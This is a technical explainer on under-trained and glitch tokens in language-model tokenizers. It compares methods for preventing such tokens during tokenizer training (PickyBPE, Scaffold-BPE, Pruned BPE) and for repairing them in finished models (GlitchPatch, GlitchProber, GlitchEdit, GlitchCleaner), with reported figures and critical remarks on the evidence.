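When a Scaffold-BPE tokenizer processes text, it first applies every merge, including those that use scaffold tokens. It then splits any scaffold tokens that are left. For example, "zona" is a scaffold token used to build "Arizona", so the tokenizer keeps "Arizona" whole but splits "zona" by itself into "zon" and "a".

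### Do models improve?

*BPE Gets Picky* reports experiments with small translation models. In a shared English and German vocabulary of 8,192 entries, a threshold of 0.9 removed 160 entries and a threshold of 0.6 removed 805. The new tokenizers encoded the test text in 0.3% to 1.1% fewer tokens. For the three language pairs tested at this vocabulary size, translation quality stayed about the same or improved slightly, by at most 0.005 on COMET, an automatic quality score.

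Most entries that PickyBPE removed were rare and had short embeddings in the model trained with ordinary BPE, while their replacements looked normal. This suggests that PickyBPE reduces under-training, but the team lacked the computing resources to train a large language model.

Lian and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They classed about 6% of an ordinary 32,000-entry vocabulary as scaffold tokens. The table shows some of the results for the largest model, in percent:

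| Test | Ordinary BPE | Scaffold-BPE |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 60.57 | 61.19 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.87 | 64.95 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 35.10 | 38.00 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 15.63 | 18.86 |

Scaffold-BPE scored higher on every reported test at all three model sizes. It also did better when Lian and colleagues trained two smaller models on exactly the same amount of text, so the gains don't come just from fitting more text into the same number of tokens. However, a three-point gain on TriviaQA is surprisingly large for a change that shortens the text by only about 0.3%. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of it, and repeating the runs with different random seeds would help show how much.

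The main drawback of both methods is that they need modified tokenizing software. Lian and colleagues describe their extra step as negligible, because a program can work out the splits in advance. In tests by Chizhov and colleagues, PickyBPE took about 135 times as long as ordinary BPE, though they note that this depends on the implementation. In the same tests, its vocabulary had slightly fewer entries that occurred in new code than ordinary BPE's did. PickyBPE doesn't check where a string comes from, so some of the freed places may have gone to more names from individual projects.

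### Newer ways to remove fragments

*Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) first trains an ordinary tokenizer, then encodes the tokenizer's training text and counts how often each token still appears. Tokens that fall below a minimum count remain available for merging but get no ID in the model's vocabulary, so the model never receives them. Tokenizer training then continues until there are enough frequent tokens to fill their places.

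The minimum number of occurrences is a percentage of how often the last token added by the ordinary tokenizer occurred when BPE created it. If that token occurred 1,000 times, a 40% setting requires at least 400 occurrences in the encoded text. At this setting, the number of hidden tokens equaled 2.2% to 2.9% of the slots for learned tokens, and the encoded text was 0.27% to 0.36% shorter. Text from a collection that the tokenizer had not used was 0.22% to 0.32% shorter.

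These vocabularies are small, at 8,000 to 18,000 entries, and Shao measured the length of the text, not the behaviour of trained models. But the final count is a more direct measure than the rules in PickyBPE and Scaffold-BPE, which are applied before later merges are known. A developer could also do the count on the model's own training data, which would catch usernames and other junk as well as fragments.

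*Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) describes a method that can merge tokens across spaces and also removes fragments while building its vocabulary. In Chizhov and colleagues' tests on code, it needed slightly more tokens than ordinary BPE.

### Unigram vocabularies

Unigram should produce fewer fragments, because it doesn't build long tokens from shorter ones, but it doesn't eliminate them. According to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, Bostrom and Durrett found in 2020 that Unigram and BPE both produce a "dead zone" of rarely used tokens, with a larger share in BPE.

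In *BPE Gets Picky*, a Unigram vocabulary of 32,768 entries had more whole words and word beginnings than BPE, but needed 14% more tokens for English and 12% more for German. That is a large increase to accept for avoiding fragments, since PickyBPE encoded the same text in slightly fewer tokens. Chizhov and colleagues also found Unigram worse than ordinary BPE on code.

Unigram also builds its vocabulary from a sample of text, so a username or an advertising phrase that is common in the sample can still get an entry. The precautions about data apply to it as much as to BPE.

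### Checks before the main run

Once the tokenizer and the training data are ready, a few checks can find faults while they are still easy to correct.

| Check | What it finds | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Count every token in the final training data, and the number of sources that contain it | Entries that the model will rarely or never see | Little extra work, since the developer tokenizes the text anyway |
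| Encode and decode every entry | Unreachable entries, especially those added by hand | Only the tokenizer |
| Encode each of the 243 bytes that UTF-8 uses | Bytes that the tokenizer can't represent | Only the tokenizer |
| Train a small model and test its tokens | Tokens that the model fails to learn, and faults in the data | A short training run |

Token counts should cover the data the model will be trained on, after cleaning and in the planned proportions. Dividing the number of training steps by a token's count gives the average number of steps between its appearances. In a run of 600,000 steps, a token that occurs six times appears about once every 100,000 steps, which gives the model little chance to learn it. No single cut-off will suit every model, but sorting tokens from lowest count to highest puts the worst cases first.

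If the list has many bad entries, rebuilding the tokenizer is usually better than deleting them. Deleting entries can make the tokenized text longer. *BPE Gets Picky* cites a 2024 study by Cognetta and colleagues in which the tokenized text grew by over 13% in some of the cases with the best translation results. Shao notes that the same study found no consistent improvement in performance.

The encode-decode check works best with the software and settings that the model will use in training and afterwards, because two versions of a tokenizer can behave differently. Land and Bartolo report that 01.AI advised against using the "fast" version of its Yi tokenizer, and that a faulty "slow" version of StableLM2's tokenizer had hidden the fact that its entries for longer numbers were unreachable. A software library update can also create new faults, so the check is worth repeating after every update.

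A small test model can reveal problems that a count misses, such as a fault in the program that loads training data. Chizhov and colleagues' test models give an idea of the computing required. Each had 100 million parameters and was trained on 15.7 billion tokens with two NVIDIA A100 graphics processors. Land and Bartolo also suggest testing on a different collection of text. If a token looks untrained only with the main collection, the preparation of that collection may have removed it.

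A test model will probably fail on more tokens than the full model, because it is smaller and has seen less text. Its results are therefore more useful for finding groups of suspicious tokens than for predicting how many will fail in the full model.

### Choices during training

BPE-dropout gives the model some training on word fragments without changing the vocabulary. The tokenizer randomly skips some merges while preparing the training text, so the same word can appear as different sequences of tokens. After training, the tokenizer normally applies every merge again.

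In the earlier example, " practitioner" and " practitioners" occur 9,990 times in total, and the fragment appears separately only 10 times. If the tokenizer skips each possible merge with a probability of 10%, the last merge fails at most about 999 times:

$$0.1 \times 9{,}990 = 999$$

The true number is lower, because the tokenizer sometimes skips an earlier merge and never forms the fragment. But even a few hundred examples would be far more than 10. The drawback is that skipped merges leave words in more pieces, which makes the training text longer.

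BPE-dropout can't help with a username that never occurs in the training data, because the data contains no word that could be split to produce it. BPE-dropout also leaves the fragments in the vocabulary, where they still take up space.

The best available comparison comes from Lian and colleagues' translation tests, which use BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference:

| Method | English to German | English to French |
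|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 29.31 | 43.20 |
| Ordinary BPE with dropout | 29.50 | 43.44 |
| Scaffold-BPE | 29.76 | 43.81 |
| Scaffold-BPE with dropout | 29.78 | 43.83 |

Lian and colleagues describe the last row as a further improvement, but a gain of 0.02 is too small to mean anything. The gains from using dropout with ordinary BPE are also small. For comparison, *BPE Gets Picky* gives a margin of about 0.7 points on its English-to-German scores. None of these results measure whether models handle fragments better, so BPE-dropout is a reasonable idea, but there is little direct evidence for it.

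The developer must also choose how to apply weight decay to the input embeddings. Ordinary decay can erase most of a rare token's vector between occurrences, as the earlier calculation showed. Applying decay only to tokens in the current batch prevents nearly all of this loss, and exempting the embeddings from decay prevents it completely.

Either change could help a model retain what it learns about rare tokens, but neither can help it learn a token that never appears in the training data. Both also make embedding length a less reliable sign of under-training in later tests. Developers who already train small test models could use them to compare these choices.

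### How much is there to gain?

The direct saving is modest. Suppose that 2,560 entries, or 2% of a vocabulary of 128,000, are completely useless. If each has 4,096 numbers in the input matrix and another 4,096 in the output matrix, the total is

$$2{,}560 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 20{,}971{,}520$$

This is about 21 million parameters, or 0.26% of an 8-billion-parameter model, and takes up 42 MB of memory at two bytes per parameter. The waste in computation is smaller still, because the model calculates an output score for every entry but looks up an input row only when its token occurs.

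Useless vocabulary entries take up a larger share of the parameters in small models. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated that if 10% of the vocabulary were useless, models of the Qwen type would waste 2.6% of their parameters at a size of 0.6 billion, 1.6% at 8 billion and 0.5% at 32 billion.

Their 10% is close to the highest share they found in practice. They examined six widely used tokenizers and classed between 4% and 10% of the entries made of basic English characters as leftover fragments. To count as a fragment, a token had to occur mostly inside longer tokens and have highly predictable neighbours. The second condition excludes useful pieces such as "re" and "ing", which combine with many different words.

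These fragments are not necessarily under-trained. If a string occurs a million times and remains a separate token in 5% of those cases, the model is still trained on it 50,000 times. The share of fragments therefore estimates how much of the vocabulary could go to more useful tokens.

Replacing under-trained vocabulary entries with more useful tokens would shorten tokenized text by roughly 0.3%, judging by the results for Scaffold-BPE and Pruned BPE. On a training run of 10 trillion tokens, that would save about 30 billion tokens. The saving may be worthwhile, but many developers will reasonably prefer a standard tokenizer that works with all existing software.

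Reliability is a better reason than saving memory to prevent under-trained tokens. One faulty entry uses almost no memory, but it can corrupt a copied file name or a line of code. Counting tokens, checking the tokenizer and limiting the influence of any single source reduce that risk without changing how the finished tokenizer works, so they should come before more complicated methods.

### Why developers keep spare entries

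Keeping some unused entries in a vocabulary can be useful. Placeholders leave room for new control markers, such as one that starts a request to an outside program, and both placeholders and padding rows can serve as a reference in later tests. One hundred placeholders in the 8-billion-parameter example would use only about 0.01% of the parameters.

Keeping the fragments has an advantage too, because other people can then run the tokenizer without special code.

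Spare entries cause few problems if users can't enter them. The tokenizer should treat a placeholder's name in a user's message as ordinary text, and the developer should search the training data for these names so that the entries stay unused.

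## Repairing glitch tokens in a finished model

Repairing a glitch token is worthwhile if the token causes mistakes in tasks people use the model for. Tang and colleagues gave five models three practical tasks, in which accuracy on glitch tokens averaged 45.2% before repair. It rose to 67.8% with their own method, GlitchPatch, which replaces each glitch token in the input with other tokens that spell the same text.

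| Task | Correct answer | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a name | Relevant to the thing named, as judged by another model | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence | Matches the original exactly, apart from spacing | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Completing computer code | Uses the given name correctly | 52.6% | 68.3% |

The repair changed only how the tokenizer's output represented the string, so the tokens must have caused at least the 22.6 points of error it removed. The remaining errors could come from difficult questions or imperfect repairs.

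One example is "fortawesome", the name of a company's icon library written as one word. A model described the icon library when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, but described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome".

Glitch tokens rarely matter in general tests. Tang and colleagues ran ten models on four standard benchmarks, and only 1.9% of the questions contained a known glitch token. The share was highest, at 7.6%, in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. GlitchPatch changed the input for 489 questions and the result for seven of them, improving five and worsening two. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens were far more common in their text collections, so developers should count the glitch tokens in their own users' requests.

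The damage also seems to be mostly limited to the token itself. When Tang and colleagues asked about other details in a sentence that contained a glitch token, three unrepaired models answered 89.4% of the questions correctly. The best candidates for repair are therefore tokens that occur in product names, file names, database fields and code, where the answer depends on the exact string. Unreachable tokens need no repair, because no user can enter them as text.

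### Filtering the input

The simplest protection is to check each request before it reaches the model. A program tokenizes the text and compares the token IDs with a list of known glitch tokens. If it finds a match, it rejects the request, warns the user or rewrites the string. This requires the model's tokenizer and the list, but no access to the model's weights.

The program should compare token IDs instead of searching for strings. A string search for "rastructure", a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, would also match "Infrastructure", which is a single normal token in the same vocabulary.

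The main side effect of filtering is that it can refuse a legitimate request or change the user's text. Adding a space to "fortawesome" may help the model recognise the name, but it would be a mistake in a web address or a line of code. Blocking the few tokens that fail Land and Bartolo's strict test would inconvenience hardly anyone, but a list based on tests of repetition, spelling and counting would cover 12% to 19.5% of the vocabulary, including some ordinary words. Filtering works best for the names of control markers and a short list of severe cases.

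### Giving unused special tokens an average vector

Some special tokens need attention before anyone fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples). Llama 3 8B comes in a base version, which continues text, and an instruct version, which answers users in a chat. The base version includes the instruct version's control markers, such as the one that ends a turn and the two that surround the speaker's role. Han (2024), in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, warns that these three markers and the reserved tokens are untrained in the base version, and that some of their embeddings are exactly zero.

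Fine-tuning the base version with the chat version's format puts these markers into every example. According to Han, the gradients can then become NaN ("not a number"), which ruins the training run. This is probably because the model divides each vector by its size before the first layer processes it. For a vector of zeros, the divisor is close to zero, so the gradient can become enormous.

A documented repair is imone, in *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a modified copy of the model published with its code. The program averages the embeddings of the first 128,000 tokens, which are the ordinary ones, and writes the result into the rows of the three markers:

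$$e_{\text{marker}} = \frac{1}{128{,}000}\sum_{j=0}^{127{,}999} e_j$$

It does this once for the input matrix and once for the output matrix, then saves the model. Whoever makes the change therefore needs to be able to edit the weights.

Han advises leaving untrained rows out of the average, because rows of zeros make it too short. This hardly matters in Llama 3, where including the 256 special rows would shorten the average by 0.2% even if all of them were zero. With 10,000 zero rows in a vocabulary of the same size, the average would be about 8% shorter.

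The average is only a starting point for training. All three markers get the same output vector, so the model always gives them the same score, and none can have a probability above one third. If fine-tuning leaves the embeddings frozen, as many parameter-efficient methods do, the model can never learn to score the end-of-turn marker above the other two. Han mentions that training both embedding matrices is another way to remove the NaN values. For longer training runs, he recommends a learning rate for these matrices that is five to ten times lower than for the rest of the model. Starting from the instruct version avoids the problem, because its markers are already trained.

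Giving a token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" an average vector would not repair it. The vector contains no information about the token's spelling, and a model couldn't distinguish two tokens that had the same vector.

### Correcting activations with GlitchProber

GlitchProber detects glitch tokens and tries to repair them by changing values inside the model as it runs. Zhang and colleagues first record how neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons respond to a random sample of normal tokens. They do this only in selected later layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2 7B). Corrections closer to the output worked less well.

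They then look for two groups of neurons. One group has values above 1 for more than 99% of the normal tokens, and the other stays at or below 1 for all of them. When a known glitch token appears in the input, the program raises the values in the normally active group and reduces those in the normally quiet group:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + \beta \quad \text{(normally active)}, \qquad a_i \leftarrow \frac{a_i}{\alpha} \quad \text{(normally quiet)}$$

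The rest of the model then runs on the corrected values. If *β* is 1.5 and *α* is 4, a normally active neuron with a value of 0.5 would rise to 2, and a normally quiet neuron with a value of 3.2 would fall to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues calculate *β* and *α* from the average difference between normal and glitch tokens, with some adjustment for each model.

In its developers' own test on five models, the method repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens, counting a token as repaired if the model could now repeat it. Using fixed values of 1.5 and 4 instead of calculated ones repaired 36.79%. The gap was small in Llama 2, where calculated values repaired 62.6% and fixed values 59.2%, so much of the benefit in that model came from pushing the neurons in the right direction rather than from calculating the exact amount.

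The method probably can't do much for a token that never appeared in the training data. The neurons that the method corrects behave alike for nearly all normal tokens, so their activations don't identify the token. Correcting them may bring the later layers back into their usual range, but the model must still identify the token from its other activations.

GlitchProber needs access to the model's internal values for every answer, and it can reduce performance on other tasks. For Llama 2 7B, Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 45.3% to 41.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 31.5% to 30.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) later reported that GlitchProber lowered Yi-6B's mathematics score from 40.7% to 11.2%, while the scores of four other models changed by less than two points.

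Measured slowdowns vary widely. Fan and colleagues saw speed drop from 66 to 12 tokens per second with what they call a simple implementation, while Tang and colleagues saw response time increase by about 9%. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on the software.

### Editing embeddings with GlitchEdit

GlitchEdit makes a permanent change to the token's embedding, so the model runs at its normal speed afterwards. Tang and colleagues introduced it in the same work as GlitchQuiz and describe it as training-free. In the version that they later used for comparison, the program mixes a glitch token's vector with those of between one and ten nearby normal tokens. If *α* is the share taken from the *k* neighbours, the new vector is

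$$e_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{glitch}} + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

The program tries values of *α* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and replaces the original vector only if the model's behaviour passes the program's tests.

The neighbours can bring the vector closer to what the layers normally process, but they don't contain the token's own spelling. With *α* at 1, two glitch tokens with the same neighbours would have identical vectors. Mixing should therefore work best for tokens whose original vectors contain some useful information. Many tokens that fail one of the three GlitchQuiz tests have such vectors, which may be why the method repairs more than half of them.

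Applying GlitchEdit requires changing the model's weights. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit also changes the token's output score. This could help the model write the token when it should, but also make it write the token by mistake.

### Training a gated add-on with GlitchCleaner

Using ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model its glitch tokens can damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of repeating tokens. Its HumanEval score fell from 12.9% to 0.9%, and its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, about the level of random guessing on a test with four options. Fan and colleagues saw less damage in five models, with average losses of 6 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MMLU. The severity probably depends on the training settings, but neither result supports using this method.

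GlitchCleaner instead leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Fan and colleagues first remove unreachable, undecodable and special tokens from the vocabulary. They ask the model to repeat each remaining token once, which gives 4,743 failures for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They then add a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of narrow matrices *A* and *B*, to selected weight matrices *W* in the later layers:

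$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{s}{r}\,AB$$

Here *r* is the adapter's rank, or width, and *s* is a scaling factor. Fan and colleagues set both to 4. The gate *λ* is 1 if the input contains any token on the list of failures and 0 otherwise.

The addition is small. In Llama 2 7B, each chosen matrix connects 4,096 values with 11,008, and Fan and colleagues add an adapter to two matrices in each of ten layers. The number of extra parameters is

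$$10 \times 2 \times 4 \times (4{,}096 + 11{,}008) = 1{,}208{,}320$$

The adapter's size is about 0.02% of the model's 6.74 billion parameters. Training uses requests to repeat each glitch token, paired with the correct answers, and changes only the adapter.

Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88% for five models, and between 93% and 99% for three newer ones. These figures measure how well the adapters learned the training task. The test appears to use the same tokens and prompts as the training examples, so a model could pass by memorising what to write after each token. When they trained adapters for spelling and counting, the repair rates in Llama 2 were also above 92%, but this doesn't show whether an adapter trained on one task helps with another.

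They also call the method lossless because the model runs in its original form when the gate is closed. That is true for prompts without a listed token, but one listed token opens the gate for the whole prompt, and the adapter can then affect the normal tokens around it. The benchmark results suggest this happened, since the scores changed and a closed gate should leave them unchanged. Gemma 2B's score fell from 11.0% to 9.3% on GSM8K and rose from 38.1% to 40.3% on MMLU. On average, the five models lost 0.4 points on one test and gained 0.3 on the other, so there is no sign of a general decline.

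The model became about 5% slower in Fan and colleagues' speed test. The method requires enough access to train the adapter and load it with the model.

### Why deleting a merge rule fails

All the repairs that change a model's internal calculations leave the glitch token in the input. The tokenizer can instead represent the same text with better-trained tokens. The most direct way to make it do so is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token.

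Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B. They deleted the final merge for every glitch token at once, re-encoded the whole vocabulary and repeated the three tests.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch rate before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch rate after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

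The deletion fixed over a third of the glitch tokens in each model but left more faulty entries than before. Normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens, so breaking a small share of them can outweigh a large share of repairs. In Llama, the deletion fixed about 8,110 glitch tokens and broke about 10,340 normal ones:

$$\frac{22{,}026 - 8{,}110 + 10{,}340}{128{,}256} \approx 18.9\%$$

The damage occurs because some glitch tokens are fragments that the tokenizer needs to build normal tokens. Qwen3.8's tokenizer, for example, builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits the longer word into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests.

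Tang and colleagues also removed the rules for the pieces of each glitch token, and then the rules for the pieces of those pieces. Each further deletion broke more normal tokens, but the share of glitch tokens repaired followed no consistent pattern. It went from 36.8% to 33.1% and then 37.8% in Llama, and from 40.7% to 44.2% and then 38.6% in Qwen.

A gentler version keeps every merge rule and splits glitch tokens only after the tokenizer has finished. "Infrastructure" then stays whole, while "rastructure" is split if it appears as a separate token. Scaffold-BPE also splits leftover fragments after merging, but the model has to be trained with its tokenizer from the start. In finished models, splitting each glitch token into the two pieces from its last merge fixed between 38% and 44% of them without breaking normal tokens. To fix more, the program has to choose a better replacement for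 each token.

### Replacing tokens with GlitchPatch

GlitchPatch searches for that replacement in advance and stores it in a table. The replacement can use any normal tokens in the vocabulary, not just the pieces BPE merged to form the glitch token. For "rastructure", one possibility is "ra" followed by "structure", if the vocabulary contains both and the model handles both well. Every candidate must decode to the same bytes as the original. GlitchPatch fixed 87.5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens when it could use the whole vocabulary, compared with 73.8% when it could use only the pieces from the merge history.

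Testing every possible sequence would take too long, so the program first gives each one a rough score. It estimates how often each piece *v* fails three short tests, and how often each neighbouring pair fails them. The score for a sequence *p* with Δ more tokens than the original is

$$J(p) = \sum_j \hat{f}(v_j) + 0.5 \sum_j \hat{f}(v_{j-1}, v_j) + 0.02\,\Delta$$

A lower score is better. If one piece of a two-piece candidate fails a third of its tests, and the pair also fails a third, the candidate scores 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.52. A candidate with three pieces and no failures scores 0.04, so reliability affects the score much more than length does.

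The program then tests the eight best candidates in complete prompts. A candidate must first pass one new test each of repetition, spelling and counting. If it does, the program compares its results with those of the original token on twelve further tests, called probes, and calculates its utility:

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

*N*<sub>fix</sub> is the number of previously failed probes that the model now passes, and *N*<sub>reg</sub> is the number of previously passed probes that it now fails. *m*<sub>+</sub> is the number of probes that the original token passed. The last term is a small penalty for lengthening the input, and 8 is the most tokens that a replacement may add.

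Suppose that the original token passes four of the twelve probes. A replacement fixes seven of the other eight, breaks none of the four and adds two tokens. Its utility is

$$U = \frac{7}{12} - 2 \times \frac{0}{4} - 0.02 \times \frac{2}{8} \approx 0.578$$

If it breaks one of the four, the utility becomes

$$U = \frac{7}{12} - 2 \times \frac{1}{4} - 0.02 \times \frac{2}{8} \approx 0.078$$

In this example, one new failure cancels six repairs. The utility of 0.078 is above the minimum of 0.05, so the program could use the replacement if no better candidate exists. With two new failures, the utility would be about −0.42 and the program would reject the replacement.

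The best candidate must also pass four new tests before its rule enters the table. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the second-best candidate. This reduces the risk of choosing a replacement that passed by luck.

When a user sends a request, the original tokenizer encodes it. GlitchPatch then looks up each token number and substitutes the stored sequence if there is one. The user's text and the model's weights stay the same. In tests where one request in ten contained a replaceable token, responses took less than 0.1% longer on average. Responses to the affected requests took 0.3% to 0.7% longer in the three models that Tang and colleagues examined in detail.

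GlitchPatch is therefore an external repair, but not every user of a model can apply it. Preparing the table requires many test prompts, and using it requires control over the token numbers that enter the model. A customer whose API accepts only text can't apply it, because the company's tokenizer would produce the glitch token again. The table also has to match the exact model, so the developer should build a new one after fine-tuning the model or changing its vocabulary. Building a table took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight NVIDIA A100 processors.

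### The tokens that GlitchPatch can't fix

About 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens have no equivalent sequence that GlitchPatch can use. Most are single bytes or other short units that can't be divided into normal tokens. The 12.5% of glitch tokens that remained faulty fall into these groups:

| Reason | Share of all glitch tokens |
|---|---|
| No usable equivalent sequence | 5.0% |
| The improvement was too small | 5.6% |
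| The replacement failed the final GlitchQuiz tests | 1.7% |
| The original failed every probe, or the replacement failed the last check | About 0.2% |

Lowering the minimum utility to zero raised the share of repaired tokens from 87.5% to 90.2%, but the additional replacements were less reliable. Having more sequences to choose from also helps. GlitchPatch repaired 85.4% of tokens with one to three possible sequences and 98.7% of those with more than 50.

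GlitchPatch changes only the input, yet most of the repaired models' answers then pass an exact repetition test. The models could therefore already write most of these strings using some sequence of tokens, and failed because they couldn't read the original token properly. Goodside similarly observed that GPT-4 could write " davidjl" from separate pieces.

Replacing the input doesn't repair the glitch token's output embedding, so a model with GlitchPatch may still be unable to write the string as a single token.

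### How the repairs compare

Tang and colleagues tested all four specialised methods on the same ten models with the same list of glitch tokens. The fix rate is the share of glitch tokens that pass all three tests after repair, and the regression rate is the share of normal tokens that now fail at least one. They report accuracy on the practical tasks for five of the ten models.

| Method | Mean fix rate | Regression rate | Accuracy on practical tasks | Preparation time | Increase in response time |
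|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0% | 67.8% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 0.046% | 57.9% | 10.4 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 0.012% | 51.9% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 0.024% | 46.8% | 2.2 hours | About 9% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model. Its lead over GlitchCleaner ranged from 5 points on GLM-4.7-Flash to 24 on the DeepSeek model. On average, GlitchPatch reduced the share of faulty vocabulary entries from 14.9% to 2.3%.

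GlitchPatch's zero regression rate follows from its design. Its replacement table contains only the IDs of glitch tokens, so when a test presents a normal token, GlitchPatch replaces nothing. The model receives the same input as before and gives the same answer at temperature 0. The test could therefore have found a different rate only if the software had a bug.

All the methods broke a tiny share of normal tokens, so their regression rates barely distinguish them. GlitchCleaner had the highest rate, breaking 713 of about 1.58 million normal tokens while fixing 185,940 glitch tokens.

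A replacement can still do harm even with zero regression, because the rate covers only tokens that originally passed all three tests. A token that fails only the counting test may work well in a normal sentence, and replacing it could make the model's answer worse. The two benchmark questions that changed from right to wrong are examples of harm, though Tang and colleagues describe them as borderline. In their test of questions about neighbouring text, GlitchPatch lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 0.3 for GlitchEdit, 0.5 for GlitchCleaner and 0.7 for GlitchProber. With 1,500 questions per method, these differences may be partly due to chance.

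Another test measured whether the repairs help a model predict the text that follows a glitch token. Tang and colleagues generated passages of about 200 tokens, each containing one glitch token, and calculated the loss on the 32 tokens after it. GlitchPatch reduced this loss by 3.8% on average and GlitchCleaner by 2.2%. The comparison is fair because those 32 tokens are the same before and after the repair. GlitchPatch reduced the loss over the whole passage by 8.4%, but that figure includes the glitch token itself. A model often gives such a token a very low probability, so replacing it can reduce the loss even if the model predicts the rest of the passage no better.

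These comparisons all come from one team's preprint, and the same lead researchers developed both GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit. No independent group appears to have repeated them. The older methods did better in their developers' own tests, where GlitchProber repaired 50% and GlitchCleaner 87%, but those tests used different models and only required them to repeat the token. Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's repair rates from the original paper instead of running it on their own list of tokens, so their comparison with it is not independent evidence either.

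The final tests may also favour GlitchPatch. It chooses replacements by testing repetition, spelling and counting, the same three skills that determine the fix rate, though with differently worded prompts. GlitchProber's developers designed it around repetition alone. The four methods ranked in the same order when Tang and colleagues considered only tokens that fail repetition, with GlitchPatch at 82.2% and GlitchProber at 22.9%. GlitchPatch also led on the practical tasks, which it did not use to choose replacements, but its lead over GlitchCleaner there was 10 points instead of 14.

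A smaller concern is that Tang and colleagues chose GlitchPatch's settings using Qwen3.8-27B and then kept them for the other nine models. GlitchPatch's fix rate for Qwen3.8 was 87.5%, only slightly above the average, so the settings don't seem to work only for that model.

In a separate test, Tang and colleagues found that all four repairs also reduced how often glitch tokens led to unsafe answers.

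GlitchPatch has a practical advantage for a company that already runs a tested model, even if its true lead is smaller. The company can remove a faulty replacement by deleting one line from the table, whereas changing the weights or layers may require retesting the whole model. The company would still have to check the new step between the tokenizer and the model, especially in software that counts tokens or uses their positions to locate text.
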